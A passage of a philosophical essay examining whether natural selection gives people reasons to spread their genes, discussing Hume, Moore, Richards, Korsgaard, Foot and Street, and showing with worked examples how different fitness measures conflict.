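Yudkowsky admits that selection also produced the tastes he uses to judge it, such as his love of novelty and complexity. He responds, "So what?", but the point needs a fuller answer because it leads to the main objection to this view. If evolved desires are suspect, so are the compassion and sense of fairness that rebels appeal to, and if they are not, it is unclear why anyone should rebel.

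Huxley faced an early version of this objection. He had insisted for thirty years that human beings, including their morals, are as much a product of nature as any weed, which made it hard to see how they could oppose nature. He replied that they do oppose it, even if logic forbade it. His example was the Forth Bridge, which is ultimately a product of natural processes but is strained a little by every breeze. He didn't need to concede anything about logic, because two products of one process can work against each other without contradiction, as foxes and rabbits do.

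Williams explains how selection could produce people who resist it. Selection has no foresight, so it can't prevent a trait favoured for one use from later serving another. Hands that evolved for swinging through trees can turn doorknobs. The ability to influence other people evolved because it served selfish ends, but campaigners use it to persuade strangers to give blood. In his *Reply to Comments*, Williams calls morality an "accidental capability" produced by a process that normally works against it. Similarly, numerical ability presumably helped some of our ancestors to have children, and couples can now use it to track fertile days and avoid pregnancy.

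This shows that rebellion is possible, but not which values people should judge by. Blackmore reports that Stanovich accepts there is no neutral standpoint from which to evaluate memes. Stanovich thinks people improve their goals by using some to revise others. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* illustrates the distinction with a heroin addict who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. Stanovich also borrows Robert Nozick's idea of "rational integration", which roughly means bringing one's desires into agreement.

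Williams mentions that kin selection favours the neglect of stepchildren. A stepfather might notice that he snaps at his stepdaughter for things he forgives in his son. He is fond of her, he believes in treating children fairly, and he promised her mother that he would. On reflection, he finds nothing he cares about that justifies the difference, so he tries to be more patient. A year later, he may realise that his idea of fairness has turned into counting presents, and his affection for both children may lead him to relax it. He can question any of his values, but only by relying on his other values.

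His fondness and his belief in fairness probably have evolutionary causes, just as his favouritism does. That doesn't undermine his decision, because he objects to the favouritism for hurting a girl he cares about, not for having evolved. The rebel can therefore reject some evolved desires and keep others without treating their evolutionary origin as a reason to trust or distrust them.

A drawback of this answer is that if people can judge their values only by their other values, the values they end up with depend partly on the ones they start with. A stepfather with no affection for the girl and no interest in fairness might reflect for years and never find a conflict among his values. His neighbours can still condemn him, and stop him if he harms her, but they can't be sure that careful thought would change his mind.

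Some biases may also be too widespread to notice. Hrdy (1988), in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, doubts that anyone can devise a broadly acceptable moral system free of constraints from our past as selfish and kin-selected replicators. Talking to people from other cultures would help someone find the prejudices she got from her own, but it would help less with a bias that all humans share.

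The rebel also has to allow for someone who examines all her values and still wants as many descendants as possible. The writer Nate Soares's thought experiments address the separate question of whether many people would want this after reflection. Such a woman wouldn't be obeying evolution, because the aim would be as much her own as the stepfather's fairness is his. The rebel can object if her pursuit of it harms other people, or ask what she hopes her descendants would be like. He can't dismiss her aim just because it has an evolutionary origin, since his compassion has one too.

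## Does being produced by selection give an agent a reason?

A woman who still wants many descendants after examining all her values has an aim of her own. Some people would go further and say that, because selection produced her, the aim would be right for her even if she didn't already have it. People who disagree about spreading genes or ideas usually disagree about this inference, which philosophers have been criticizing and revising since Darwin's time.

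### Hume's gap

In the 1730s, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would discuss what is the case, then suddenly start saying what people ought to do, without explaining the change. Klenk's textbook chapter *Evolutionary Ethics* quotes the passage and calls the ban on such steps Hume's Law.

1. All your ancestors reproduced.
2. So you ought to reproduce.

The first line is true of everybody, but the second doesn't follow from it. Nearly all of those ancestors also lived without antibiotics, and nobody infers that we should. Adding a premise, such as "people ought to do whatever selection favoured in their ancestors", makes the argument valid, but only because that premise is already a claim about what people ought to do.

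Hume's point also applies to arguments that have nothing to do with evolution. "This would hurt him, so you shouldn't do it" needs another premise, that we shouldn't hurt people without a good reason. We rarely state it because hardly anyone doubts it. So the view that people should spread their genes could still be right despite the gap between "is" and "ought", but it needs a defence that biology can't provide by itself.

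Biology can still matter once we accept a moral premise. Klenk's example is a man whose swearing offends people. If we already believe that people are to blame only for what they could have avoided, it matters whether he has Tourette syndrome. The diagnosis helps us apply that rule, but it isn't why we accept it.

### Spencer and Moore

Herbert Spencer, the best-known Victorian advocate of evolutionary ethics, thought that evolution could justify moral behaviour as well as explain it. Klenk quotes Frederick Pollock, a student at Cambridge when Spencer was most popular, who recalled that he and his friends expected natural selection to solve every riddle and give them a new system of ethics.

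According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spencer believed that evolution moved toward "more evolved" creatures, by which he meant ones whose lives were longer and richer in thought, feeling and action. He thought the highest conduct would appear in permanently peaceful societies, where people helped each other and could raise their families without hindering others. This view is much gentler than what most people now associate with social Darwinism.

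Spencer's ideal of long, rich and peaceful lives is reasonable, but it doesn't come from Darwin's theory. Natural selection has no destination, and Darwinists don't rank a human being as "more evolved" than a barnacle. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals that had a gut, and they do well without one. Spencer's ideal doesn't support gene-spread either, because a rich life and a large number of descendants are different things.

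Other people drew harsher conclusions from evolution. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck without her consent, as the probable parent of "socially inadequate offspring". Klenk attributes such eugenics programmes to a misreading of evolutionary theory. These programmes don't even favour fitness, since the state's complaint was that Buck was likely to have children. The people who sterilised her used another standard to decide whose children were worth having.

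In a famous 1903 objection to Spencer, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good" can't mean "more evolved", because someone who understands both terms can still wonder whether more evolved conduct is good. If the terms meant the same thing, that would be as silly as wondering whether a bachelor is unmarried. Philosophers call this the open-question argument. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, which nobody can define by listing its parts, and that Spencer had committed what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy.

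Klenk says the effect on evolutionary ethics was devastating. He quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who joked in 1995 that a student only had to murmur the name of the fallacy to get full marks and move on to the next exam question.

Moore's argument may be too quick, because the answer to an open question can be yes. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and chemists discovered that it was. Some philosophers think that moral facts are natural facts which science could discover in a similar way. In *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, Millum (2008) sketches an account of the biological function of morality that suggests what such facts might be. Moore's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that "good" and "adaptive" differ in meaning, and two terms with different meanings can refer to the same thing.

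### Hanson's reply

In one sentence of *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson answers Moore's charge of a naturalistic fallacy by saying that it is no more a criticism of evolutionary ethics than of "any other concrete claims about where lies moral value".

If Moore's argument disqualified fitness, it would also disqualify happiness and obedience to God, because "This would make people happier, but is it good?" and "God commands this, but is it good?" are open questions too. Utilitarians avoid the argument by saying that happiness is what is good, not that the word "good" means happiness. Someone who values fitness can say the same about fitness.

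So Hanson is right, since no definition rules out fitness being good. His reply answers anyone who thinks that naming the fallacy settles the matter.

But the reply shows only that Moore's argument counts equally against fitness and happiness, which gives no grounds for choosing between them. A utilitarian can go on to make a positive case for happiness. Anyone who has had a toothache knows what is bad about it, and has every reason to think that other people's toothaches are much the same. It is hard to find a similar case for fitness, since a gene can become more common without making anyone happier or freer. Anyone who says that fitness has final value needs such a case, although Hanson's instrumental argument doesn't.

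The reply also doesn't answer Hume's objection that facts about what is the case don't by themselves imply what we ought to do. People often call both this and Moore's objection the "naturalistic fallacy", but Hume was attacking an inference, while Moore's target was a definition. Utilitarians face Hume's objection too, and they respond by openly asserting that suffering is bad and inviting people to disagree.

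Hanson adds that calling morals independent of evolution makes much less sense now that we see each culture's morals as a product of cultural evolution. One reader commented that physics also reached us through cultural evolution, and that someone who believes in moral truth will think morality is as independent of that process as physics is. This is a good answer, because the culture of the Holy Roman Empire explains how Kepler came to have accurate records of Mars's position but not why its orbit is an ellipse.

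Someone who thinks people invented morality can't use this comparison, since on their view there are no independent moral facts for moral beliefs to match. But they don't have to treat morality's history as binding either. A parliament can repeal a law however it was passed, and its members will want to know whether the law does any good.

### Richards's attempt to cross the gap

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at Chicago, made the most determined modern attempt to get from evolution to "ought" in *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics*, published in 1986. In *Justification Through Biological Faith*, his reply to critics the same year, he asks them to assume that selection among relatives and groups left people disposed to care about the welfare of their community, to help those in distress even to their own disadvantage, and to approve of others who do. He doesn't try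 to prove this account, but he claims that if it is true, moral conclusions follow from it without fallacy.

Richards's first argument compares moral reasoning with logic. Someone who knows that the streets are wet whenever it rains, and sees that it is raining, concludes that the streets are wet. They rely on a rule of inference, modus ponens, which they don't need to state as an extra premise. Richards thinks that people have also evolved to follow a practical rule: from "Action x enhances the community good", conclude "I ought to perform x". On this view, a man who sees a child drowning can conclude directly from that fact that he ought to try to save her, and his argument has no missing premise.

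This is plausible as an account of how the man thinks. But if we turn a premise into a rule, we have to defend the rule instead. People probably evolved to follow some much less attractive rules, such as one that leads from "He insulted me in front of my friends" to "I ought to hit him". If a rule were sound because it evolved, this one would be as sound as the rule about drowning children. The comparison with logic has the same problem. After five reds in a row, many gamblers feel sure that black is due. Perhaps that habit evolved too, but we can tell from the mathematics of chance that it is a mistake, without knowing where it came from.

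The moral philosopher Alan Gewirth raised a similar objection, pointing out that evolution can also account for murderous impulses. Richards replies that those impulses have different causes. He says moral acts come from altruistic motives produced by kin and group selection, combined with beliefs about what benefits the community and an intention to act on them. He says these causes logically cannot produce an immoral act. This is true only because he defines a moral act as one done intentionally out of regard for the community's welfare. Since selection produced both good and bad motives, he is relying on his definition to separate them.

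The definition has strange results. Richards is prepared to call an Inca priest good even though he sacrifices a girl every year, because the priest sincerely means to help his people. A moral theory should arguably give more weight to the harm done to the girl.

Richards has another argument for people who reject the altruistic rule. He says we ought to heed the community's welfare because we have evolved to be moral creatures, who act altruistically. This inference depends on a more general rule, that if y is fundamentally x, then y ought to act in x-fashion. In the original paper, he argued that "ought" has the same sense in ethics as in science, where we use it to say what to expect from things with a given structure.

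The standard criticism is that "ought" has two different senses here. "The train ought to be here by now" is a prediction, and a late train hasn't done anything wrong. If people are fundamentally altruistic, we can predict that a man on the bank will jump in after the child. If he walks away, our prediction was mistaken, but it doesn't follow that he acted badly. The rule also applies to every other kind of character, so it implies that a fundamentally cruel man ought to be cruel. Richards accepted that Moore had never objected to mere predictions, and he tried to supply what was missing. But the fact that altruism evolved can't make it morally better than cruelty, because cruelty evolved too.

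Richards makes a better point about method. He says that philosophers defend any framework, even modern logic, by showing that it fits particular judgments they are already confident in, and many philosophers do work this way. But then the altruistic rule is supported by its fit with our judgment that the man should save the child, and we could make that judgment without knowing anything about selection. The aim of spreading one's genes fits our judgments badly, since it would justify the fertility doctor in secretly using his own sperm.

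Even if Richards had succeeded, he would have shown only that people ought to care for their communities. The woman choosing between a third child and a book would have to ask which would do her community more good, and she might well choose the book.

### A sacrifice for the species

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. She calls this the normative question, and it becomes urgent when morality requires something hard, such as giving up one's life.

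Korsgaard gives the example of Bernard Mandeville, who suggested in the eighteenth century, with some irony, that politicians invented virtue to control people. She doesn't think this is unreasonable as an account of how moral practices began, but she argues that nobody who believed it would stay committed to those practices. She asks why anyone should give up their heart's desire because a politician wants to control them.

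She then applies the same test to evolution. In a passage quoted in the blog post *normativity and motivation* (2017), she imagines a theory on which right actions are those that promote the preservation of the species. Its supporters can prove that humans have therefore evolved deep and powerful instincts to do right. (Few biologists would accept the theory, since selection rarely works for the good of a whole species, but her point doesn't depend on its being true.) Seen from outside, the theory is adequate because it explains why people feel bound to do certain things and why they sometimes die doing them.

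Someone who believes the theory and is morally required to give up his life may well wonder why the survival of the species should matter so much more than his own life or the happiness of the people he loves. In Korsgaard's example, he is hiding Jews in his house and Nazis are at the door. He feels he must protect the people he is hiding, but he believes this feeling is an instinct for preserving the species, and he might ask why he should risk his life for a species that produced the Nazis.

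Perhaps the instinct is so strong that he goes through with it anyway. The theory would then have predicted his behaviour correctly, but to him the instinct would be more like a compulsion, and he would have no reason to refuse a cure.

Preserving the species fails as a reason for a man to keep sheltering people in his house. He has a much better reason to do so, because they will die if he gives them up. That reason still holds whatever he discovers about where his concern for them came from. So an evolutionary explanation needn't weaken anyone's commitments, but it can't replace the reasons they already had.

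Korsgaard argues that authority can't consist in power of any kind. If she is right, the strength of evolution's pull doesn't give it a claim on us. Thomas Hobbes traced God's authority to his irresistible power, and she takes the sovereign's authority, on his view, to rest on the ability to punish. It follows that a crime someone gets away with is no crime. She says the same thing happens if obligations get their authority from the strength of our sympathetic feelings, because a person without those feelings would have no obligations. Similarly, if the reason to have children came from the strength of the desire for them, a woman who had never felt the desire would have no such reason, and she is just the person the defender of gene-spread wanted to persuade. Pointing out that her genes may disappear if she has no children doesn't help, because she will never suffer that consequence as a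 penalty, and even a real penalty would show only that it was prudent to obey.

A defender might simply assert, without further argument, that we have reason to spread our genes. Moral realists of one kind say the same about duties in general. Korsgaard complains that such realists need something to end the demand for reasons, and so just declare that the duties they already believed in will end it. Realists will object that everyone has to stop somewhere, and that "pain is bad" is a sensible place to stop. But very few people who think about how common their genes will be in the year 2500 find that it matters, whereas most people who think about pain do find it bad.

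Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, argues that biologists who look for the beginnings of morality in animal altruism have given too little attention to one feature of morality, people's ability to do something because they think they ought to. Selection may well have produced this ability. But a person who has it, unlike a bee, can ask of any impulse, including those that selection favoured, whether she should act on it.

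### Hearts, wolves and childless people

Biology seems to contain at least one kind of standard. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its selected function, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise is a side effect. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore defective, even though nobody designed it. If hearts can fail by a natural standard, perhaps people can too, and a childless person might seem the obvious example.

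But a thing can fail to perform its function without anyone having a reason to mind. The selected function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, and nearly all sperm fail. A trait can also cause harm by performing its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a tendency to kill stepchildren is probably an adaptation in a number of species. If human males had such a tendency for similar reasons, it would be better for a stepfather to lack it, even though selection had favoured it.

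Doctors already care about an organ's function only insofar as it is good for the patient. A cardiologist repairs a failing heart because the patient wants to live. If the same patient then asks for a pill that stops her ovaries from releasing eggs, a decent doctor will prescribe it, even though her ovaries are working exactly as they should.

It is also unclear whether a person has a selected function at all. The heart has one because of what earlier hearts did for the bodies they were in, but a person isn't an organ of a larger body. If a woman decides not to have children, every part of her may be working properly, including her brain.

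The philosopher Philippa Foot defends a different kind of natural standard in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She thinks we judge a living thing by how members of its species live. Deer escape from predators by running, so a slow deer is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt. Human beings can't live well unless they can rely on one another, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him. In her view, moral faults are natural defects in a person's will.

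Foot holds that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, since reproduction belongs to the life of every species, but she denies that choosing not to have them is a defective choice. Human good, she thinks, is not the same as the good of plants and animals, and someone may have work to do that gives them reason to give up family life. She also separates her idea of function from the evolutionary one. Calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the history of the species, whereas she is interested in the part the feature plays in the lives of the species' present members. Her defense of natural standards therefore gives no support to the view that an agent should aim to spread its genes.

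William FitzPatrick, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that Foot can't rely on biology to support her view. In *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), he argues that the features of organisms are ultimately for replicating genes, not for the welfare of the organism or its group. For example, a male langur that kills another male's infants may have nothing biologically wrong with him.

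Although this account makes copying genes the real end of every organism, FitzPatrick concludes that the more clearly we see what biological ends are, the less they look like standards by which a person should live. Foot can reply that she never meant ends of that kind, and her distinction between history and present life supports her. But she then has to say what makes a human life go well, and most of her answer will have to come from thinking about human life, because biology would give her ends like the langur's.

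In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel imagines us learning that other creatures had bred the human race for food. We would then have a much more definite purpose than anything evolution provides, since somebody made us for it. Nagel says this still wouldn't give our lives meaning. We wouldn't know whether the creatures' own lives had any significance, and even if being their food made us important to them, it isn't clear how that would make our lives meaningful to us.

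If humans had been bred for food, a man who discovered that he was too lean to eat would be a failure by the breeders' standard, but he would be delighted. If a purpose that someone actually had for us can fail to give us a reason to fulfil it, the mere fact that our bodies are good at getting genes copied can't give us a reason to spread them either.

Believers may object that Nagel chose a hostile maker, and that a loving God's purposes for us would give us a reason to act on them. That may be so, but the reason would then depend on God's love or wisdom, which natural selection lacks.

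### If selection undermines our values

Some philosophers argue that if selection shaped our values, perhaps we shouldn't trust them. People sometimes conclude from these "debunking arguments" that fitness is the only thing left to aim at.

Sharon Street gives the most influential version of this argument in her 2006 article *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She starts by claiming that selection has had an enormous influence on our judgments about value, including the judgment that we have reason to protect our children. She then challenges realists, who think there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels, to explain how selection is related to those truths.

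A realist might say that selection shaped our evaluative judgments in ways unrelated to their truth, but then we would have to be very lucky for those judgments to be anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

Selection favours accurate beliefs about tigers, because a creature that is often wrong about where the tiger is will leave fewer descendants. A realist might say that selection also favoured ancestors who could see what was truly valuable, but this argument works much less well for values. Parents who felt that they had reason to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. This would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct, so we can explain it without appealing to moral truth.

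Street concludes that realism is false, and that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of the creatures who value things. She doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson had taken a bleaker view in the 1980s. They thought that ethics is an illusion produced by our genes, and that it makes us cooperate because we believe it is more than an illusion. According to Richards, Ruse happily accepts that moral precepts have no justification.

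If Ruse is right that claims about what people ought to do have no justification, then nobody is really obliged to keep promises or feed the hungry. But nobody is obliged to spread their genes either, because that obligation would need the same kind of justification. Similarly, a shopper who discovers that advertising created most of his tastes has grounds for doubting them, but this gives him no reason to maximise the advertisers' sales.

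Street's conclusion gives no more support to fitness as an aim. If value depends on what people value, only those who value fitness on reflection have a reason to pursue it. A woman who wants as many descendants as possible has a reason to have them, just as a woman who wants to write books has a reason to write.

A defender might answer that fitness should still count as an aim even if debunking undermines other values. As Alexander pointed out, people didn't evolve to want copies of their genes as such. The defender concludes that the belief in fitness as an aim is one of the few moral beliefs that evolution can't have produced, so a debunker has no grounds for distrusting it.

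Even if this is true, the defender still needs a positive reason to hold the belief. Evolution presumably didn't produce the belief that we ought to count blades of grass either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who think that we should impoverish ourselves and have fewer children to help distant strangers, or even stop having children altogether, and it is hard to see how selection could have distorted their reasoning that way. If escaping the debunking argument counted in favour of a belief, it would support theirs as much as the defender's.

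These examples also raise doubt about the debunkers' premise that selection has thoroughly shaped our values. *The Inclusivist Anomaly and the Limits of Evolutionary Explanation*, a chapter by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, argues that the morality many people now hold is much more inclusive than we would expect if selection explained most of it. Many people think that foreigners matter as much as their neighbours, for example. The debunking argument is weaker against any of our values that come from reasoning. A debunker can reply that people reason from intuitions shaped by selection, so their conclusions might be distorted too. The encyclopedia accepts that this is a serious worry but thinks it unclear how far it extends, which seems fair.

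Other writers debunk some values to promote others. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene studied how people respond to two imaginary cases, which the encyclopedia describes. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would throw the switch but not push the man. Greene found that the bridge case tends to activate brain areas associated with emotion, while the switch case tends to activate areas associated with higher cognition. He suggests that our horror at pushing the man evolved to restrain violence at close quarters, and that we should rely more on reasoning about which action has the best consequences.

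Greene's explanation is open to dispute. The encyclopedia describes a variation in which you pull a lever that knocks the man off the bridge, so the violence is no longer up close. If people still object, closeness can't be the whole explanation. But if Greene is right, he has set aside an evolved response and replaced it with concern for everyone's welfare. He doesn't suggest that the person at the switch should favor relatives.

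## Is fitness definite enough to be an aim?

Suppose the woman with two children decides to maximise her fitness. She doesn't need proof that she ought to want this, but she still has to work out what she wants, because biologists use "fitness" for several quantities. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) discusses four definitions: tautological, Darwinian, Thodayan and inclusive fitness. The geneticist J. M. Thoday measured fitness by the chance of still having descendants after a very long time, which is not the same as having many children now.

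Biologists can use several measures of fitness because they can choose whichever suits the question they are studying. Someone who makes fitness their aim has to choose one measure, and the choice sometimes affects how they should live to achieve it.

### Genes, individuals and groups

A person's genes don't all benefit from the same things, so "spread my genes" is not a single instruction. An ordinary gene has a one-in-two chance of reaching each child, but a few genes get into more than half of the eggs or sperm. Suppose a man who would normally have four children carries a gene that reaches nine in ten of his children but damages his sperm, so that he has only three. That gene leaves 2.7 copies on average, and his other genes leave 1.5 each. With ordinary inheritance and four children, each gene would have left two. The gene's effect on his sperm is therefore good for that gene and bad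 for the rest.

Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, settle such conflicts in favour of the majority of genes. They imagine a "reference gene" that is rare, passes fairly to offspring and hardly ever affects the body, so that whatever spreads it also spreads most of the other genes. They expect the majority to prevail in the long run, because when one gene spreads at the others' expense, selection favours changes elsewhere in the genome that stop it. An agent could adopt the reference gene as her standard, but it would be an odd aim in life, since the gene is imaginary and has almost no effects.

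Measuring a whole individual's fitness also requires choosing whether to count the offspring it owes to others' help. The animal in the earlier example has three offspring, owes one of them to a sibling's help and enables that sibling to have one more. Its fitness is 2.5 under Hamilton's definition, which leaves out the offspring it owes to others, and 3.5 under Fromhage and Jennions's, which counts all its own offspring. The difference often doesn't affect a decision, because help that will come anyway adds the same amount to every option. But if a woman could have a third baby only with her sister's help, Hamilton's definition arguably wouldn't count that baby towards her fitness at all, while Fromhage and Jennions's would count it fully.

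She might also care about the fitness of a group. A soldier who dies to save his regiment leaves fewer descendants, but his country may do better for it. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bourrat argues that selection among groups is only a by-product of selection among individuals, and that this becomes clear when biologists compare the two in the same environment over the same period. If he is right, group selection is not a separate process that the soldier could side with. The soldier can still want his country to outlive him, but he can't cite biology as a reason to put either one first.

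### Numbers, shares and generations

A doctor in a village of a hundred families discovers a cure for a childhood fever. Without it, each family raises two children. If she keeps it secret and treats only her own children, she will raise three and the other families will raise two each. If she sells it to everyone, the other families will raise three each, and the income will let her raise four.

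| | Her children | All children | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cure secret | 3 | 201 | 1.49% |
| Sells it to everyone | 4 | 301 | 1.33% |

She should sell the cure if she aims to maximise the number of her children, but let her neighbours' children die if she aims to maximise her share of the next generation. The two aims require the same choice whenever it affects only her own family, because having more children then also raises her share. They can require different choices when she also affects how many children other people have.

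A similar ambiguity underlies an online debate, *Are humans misaligned with evolution*. One participant says that the correct measure is the success of the whole species' genes, by which humans have done enormously well. If the measure is instead whether each man spreads his own genes as far as he could, humans do badly, since few men try to. These verdicts don't conflict, because they use different measures. Another participant agrees that humans have succeeded, but complains that people use inclusive fitness as "a confused mess of 2 very different concepts".

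*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post, questions whether selection in general depends on relative fitness. A commenter replies that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is another way of writing it when the population stays the same size. When the size changes, the theory becomes more complicated. Biologists have worked on those complications, but their equations can't be used to decide whether the doctor should care about four children or 1.49 per cent.

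She can't avoid the choice by copying selection either, because selection can make a whole population less fertile. In Dawkins's forest of tall trees, for example, each tree uses resources to grow wood that it could have used to grow fruit, so the average tree may leave fewer offspring than if they had all stayed short.

The woman also has to decide which generation to count. If she has six children, she might have so little to give each of them that they have only one child apiece. If she has three, she might be able to give each enough to raise three of their own. Having six would then give her more children but only six grandchildren instead of nine. There is no obvious generation at which to stop counting, and a later one could favor having six again. If she adopts Thoday's measure, she may do best to have fewer children and settle them in different countries, so that no single disaster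 can kill them all.

### Good years and bad years

The measures can disagree even after she has chosen whose offspring to count and when. Imagine two types of organism that reproduce once a year. Type A doubles every year. Type B quadruples in good years and halves in bad ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. B's expected growth is

½ × 4 + ½ × ½ = 2.25

times a year, which is more than A's 2. But in ten years with five good and five bad, B multiplies by 4⁵ × (½)⁵ = 32, while A multiplies by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

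Both calculations are correct. B's expected size after ten years is 2.25¹⁰ (about 3,325) times its original size, but most of that average comes from a few lucky runs.

| Good years out of ten | B multiplies by | A multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

B needs at least seven good years to finish ahead of A, and the chance of that is about 17 per cent. The chance of ten good years in a row is only 1 in 1,024, yet that outcome alone adds 1,024 to B's expected size, as much as A is certain to reach. Over a century, B's chance of finishing ahead falls below 1 in 2,000, even though its expected size pulls further ahead of A's.

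So an agent who wants the largest expected number of descendants should choose to be a B, but one who wants to do better than her rivals in most possible futures should choose to be an A. Expected share of the population is a third measure. If the two types start out equally common, B will make up two-thirds of the population after a good year and a fifth after a bad one. B's expected share therefore falls from 50 to 43 per cent in the first year, even though its expected number rises faster than A's.

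The result also depends on all the Bs having good and bad years at the same time. If each B's luck were independent, about half of a large population would quadruple in any year while the rest halved. B would then multiply by about 2.25 every year and outgrow A. A family can make its children's luck more independent by scattering them instead of putting them all on one flood plain, where they would share good and bad years like the original Bs.

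### Do organisms act as if they were maximising anything?

Perhaps an agent can use biology to choose a measure of fitness. If selection makes organisms behave as if they were maximising one particular quantity, that quantity would be a better candidate for what fitness is than the alternatives. Hamilton thought that selection does this with inclusive fitness. In 2006 the biologist Alan Grafen gave the idea a mathematical foundation by linking changes in gene frequencies to the choices of an individual trying to maximise something. His argument assumes that costs and benefits are additive, so that help is worth the same to an animal whatever the animal itself is doing.

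Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, test how much depends on that assumption. In their model, an infinite population reproduces asexually, and each organism carries a gene that makes it either help its partner or refuse. Relatedness, r, is constant and is defined as how much more likely a helper is than a refuser to have a helper as a partner. They then imagine rational players who face the same choice and want to maximise some quantity. The players should end up at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only her own. If the equilibria match what selection produces, organisms act as if they were maximising that quantity.

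With additive payoffs, inclusive fitness passes this test. Okasha and Martens define it as a player's own payoff plus r times her partner's. Both players then help when rb > c, which is also when selection spreads the gene for helping. Even in this case, several other quantities also pass, since they lead to the same choices.

Now suppose that partners who both help get in each other's way. Let relatedness be ½. Helping lowers an animal's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 12, except that when both help, each loses 4. An animal's own payoffs are then as follows.

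| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Animal helps | 7 | −1 |
| Animal refuses | 12 | 0 |

An animal that wanted to maximise its inclusive fitness would refuse to help if its partner was helping, because refusing would give it 12 + ½ × (−1) = 11.5 and helping would give it 7 + ½ × 7 = 10.5. If its partner was refusing, it would do better to help. In the only equilibrium where both animals follow the same strategy, each helps five times in six.

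In the model, selection leads all the animals to help. Once nearly all of them do, a helper gets 7, while a refuser averages only 6 because relatives tend to share the gene, and so half the time its partner also refuses. An inclusive-fitness maximiser would not behave as these animals do.

Okasha and Martens find another quantity that does match, a weighted average of what the animal gets from its partner's actual choice and what it would get if its partner copied it. In this example, each has a weight of ½. If the partner helps, helping scores 7 and refusing scores ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6, so the animal helps, as selection requires. But this average would be a strange purpose to adopt in life, and Okasha and Martens say there is no guarantee that it works in more complicated models.

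Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked the same question in 2015 about a population divided into small local groups. They found no simple and general goal that individuals would appear to pursue, because selection in their model depends on a gene's success over many generations, which no simple sum of one individual's payoffs captures. When selection is weak, however, individuals behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs.

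Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, are more dismissive. To calculate an animal's inclusive fitness, a biologist has to divide offspring into portions that different individuals caused. They point out that an insect queen might be able to reproduce only if several groups of specialised workers act together. If she would have no offspring without the foragers and none without the nurses, it makes no sense to ask how many of her offspring each group produced. In experiments on microbes, too, the effects of cooperation haven't simply added up.

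More than a hundred scientists signed a statement that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection. Allen and colleagues say this claim relies on a statistical method that takes the outcome as given and looks for costs and benefits that would fit it, whether or not they correspond to anything the animals did. In one of their examples, a jealous animal seeks out successful neighbours and attacks them. An attack reduces the victim's offspring from five to four and the attacker's from one to none. Because the victims still have more offspring than average, the method classifies the attacks as costly cooperation.

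This weakens the claim that Hamilton's rule explains every case of selection. Okasha and Martens add that even if the rule always holds, it doesn't follow that individuals maximise anything, because the costs and benefits in the general version can change as genes become more or less common. A goal that changed with those costs and benefits would not explain much.

Allen and colleagues conclude that evolution does not generally maximise inclusive fitness "or any other quantity". When a trait's success depends on how common it is, selection may never reach a stable outcome. For example, bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the poison wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote take over. Without the poison, the antidote is wasteful too, and strains that make neither take over. A strain that makes both can then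 kill its rivals again.

Fromhage and Jennions think biologists have given up on maximisation too soon. They argue that organisms tend to maximise inclusive fitness even when payoffs aren't additive, as long as inclusive fitness includes all of an animal's own offspring and biologists allow for the effects of the rest of the genome.

To apply their argument to the helpers above, suppose everyone helps, but a gene elsewhere in the genome occasionally makes its bearer refuse. By refusing, the bearer gains 5 (from 7 to 12) and its partner loses 8. At a relatedness of ½, that loss counts as 4, so the gene gains overall. The gene rarely acts in both partners at once, so they seldom both refuse. Selection could therefore favour many such genes and move the animals towards the strategy that an agent aiming to maximise its inclusive fitness would choose. This can't happen in Okasha and Martens's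 model, where a single inherited type fixes what each animal does.

They may be right about animals with large genomes and plenty of time to evolve, though they present the argument about gradual change as a heuristic and don't model the genetics in detail. They predict that at a given time and in given surroundings, animals will tend to have traits that give higher inclusive fitness than the feasible alternatives. They don't claim that inclusive fitness rises over evolutionary time.

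Even if Fromhage and Jennions have found the best measure for predicting animal behaviour, an agent who adopts it chooses it because it predicts well. Predictive accuracy is a good reason for a biologist to use the measure, but it doesn't settle what the doctor should do with the cure.

### What the moth breeder wants

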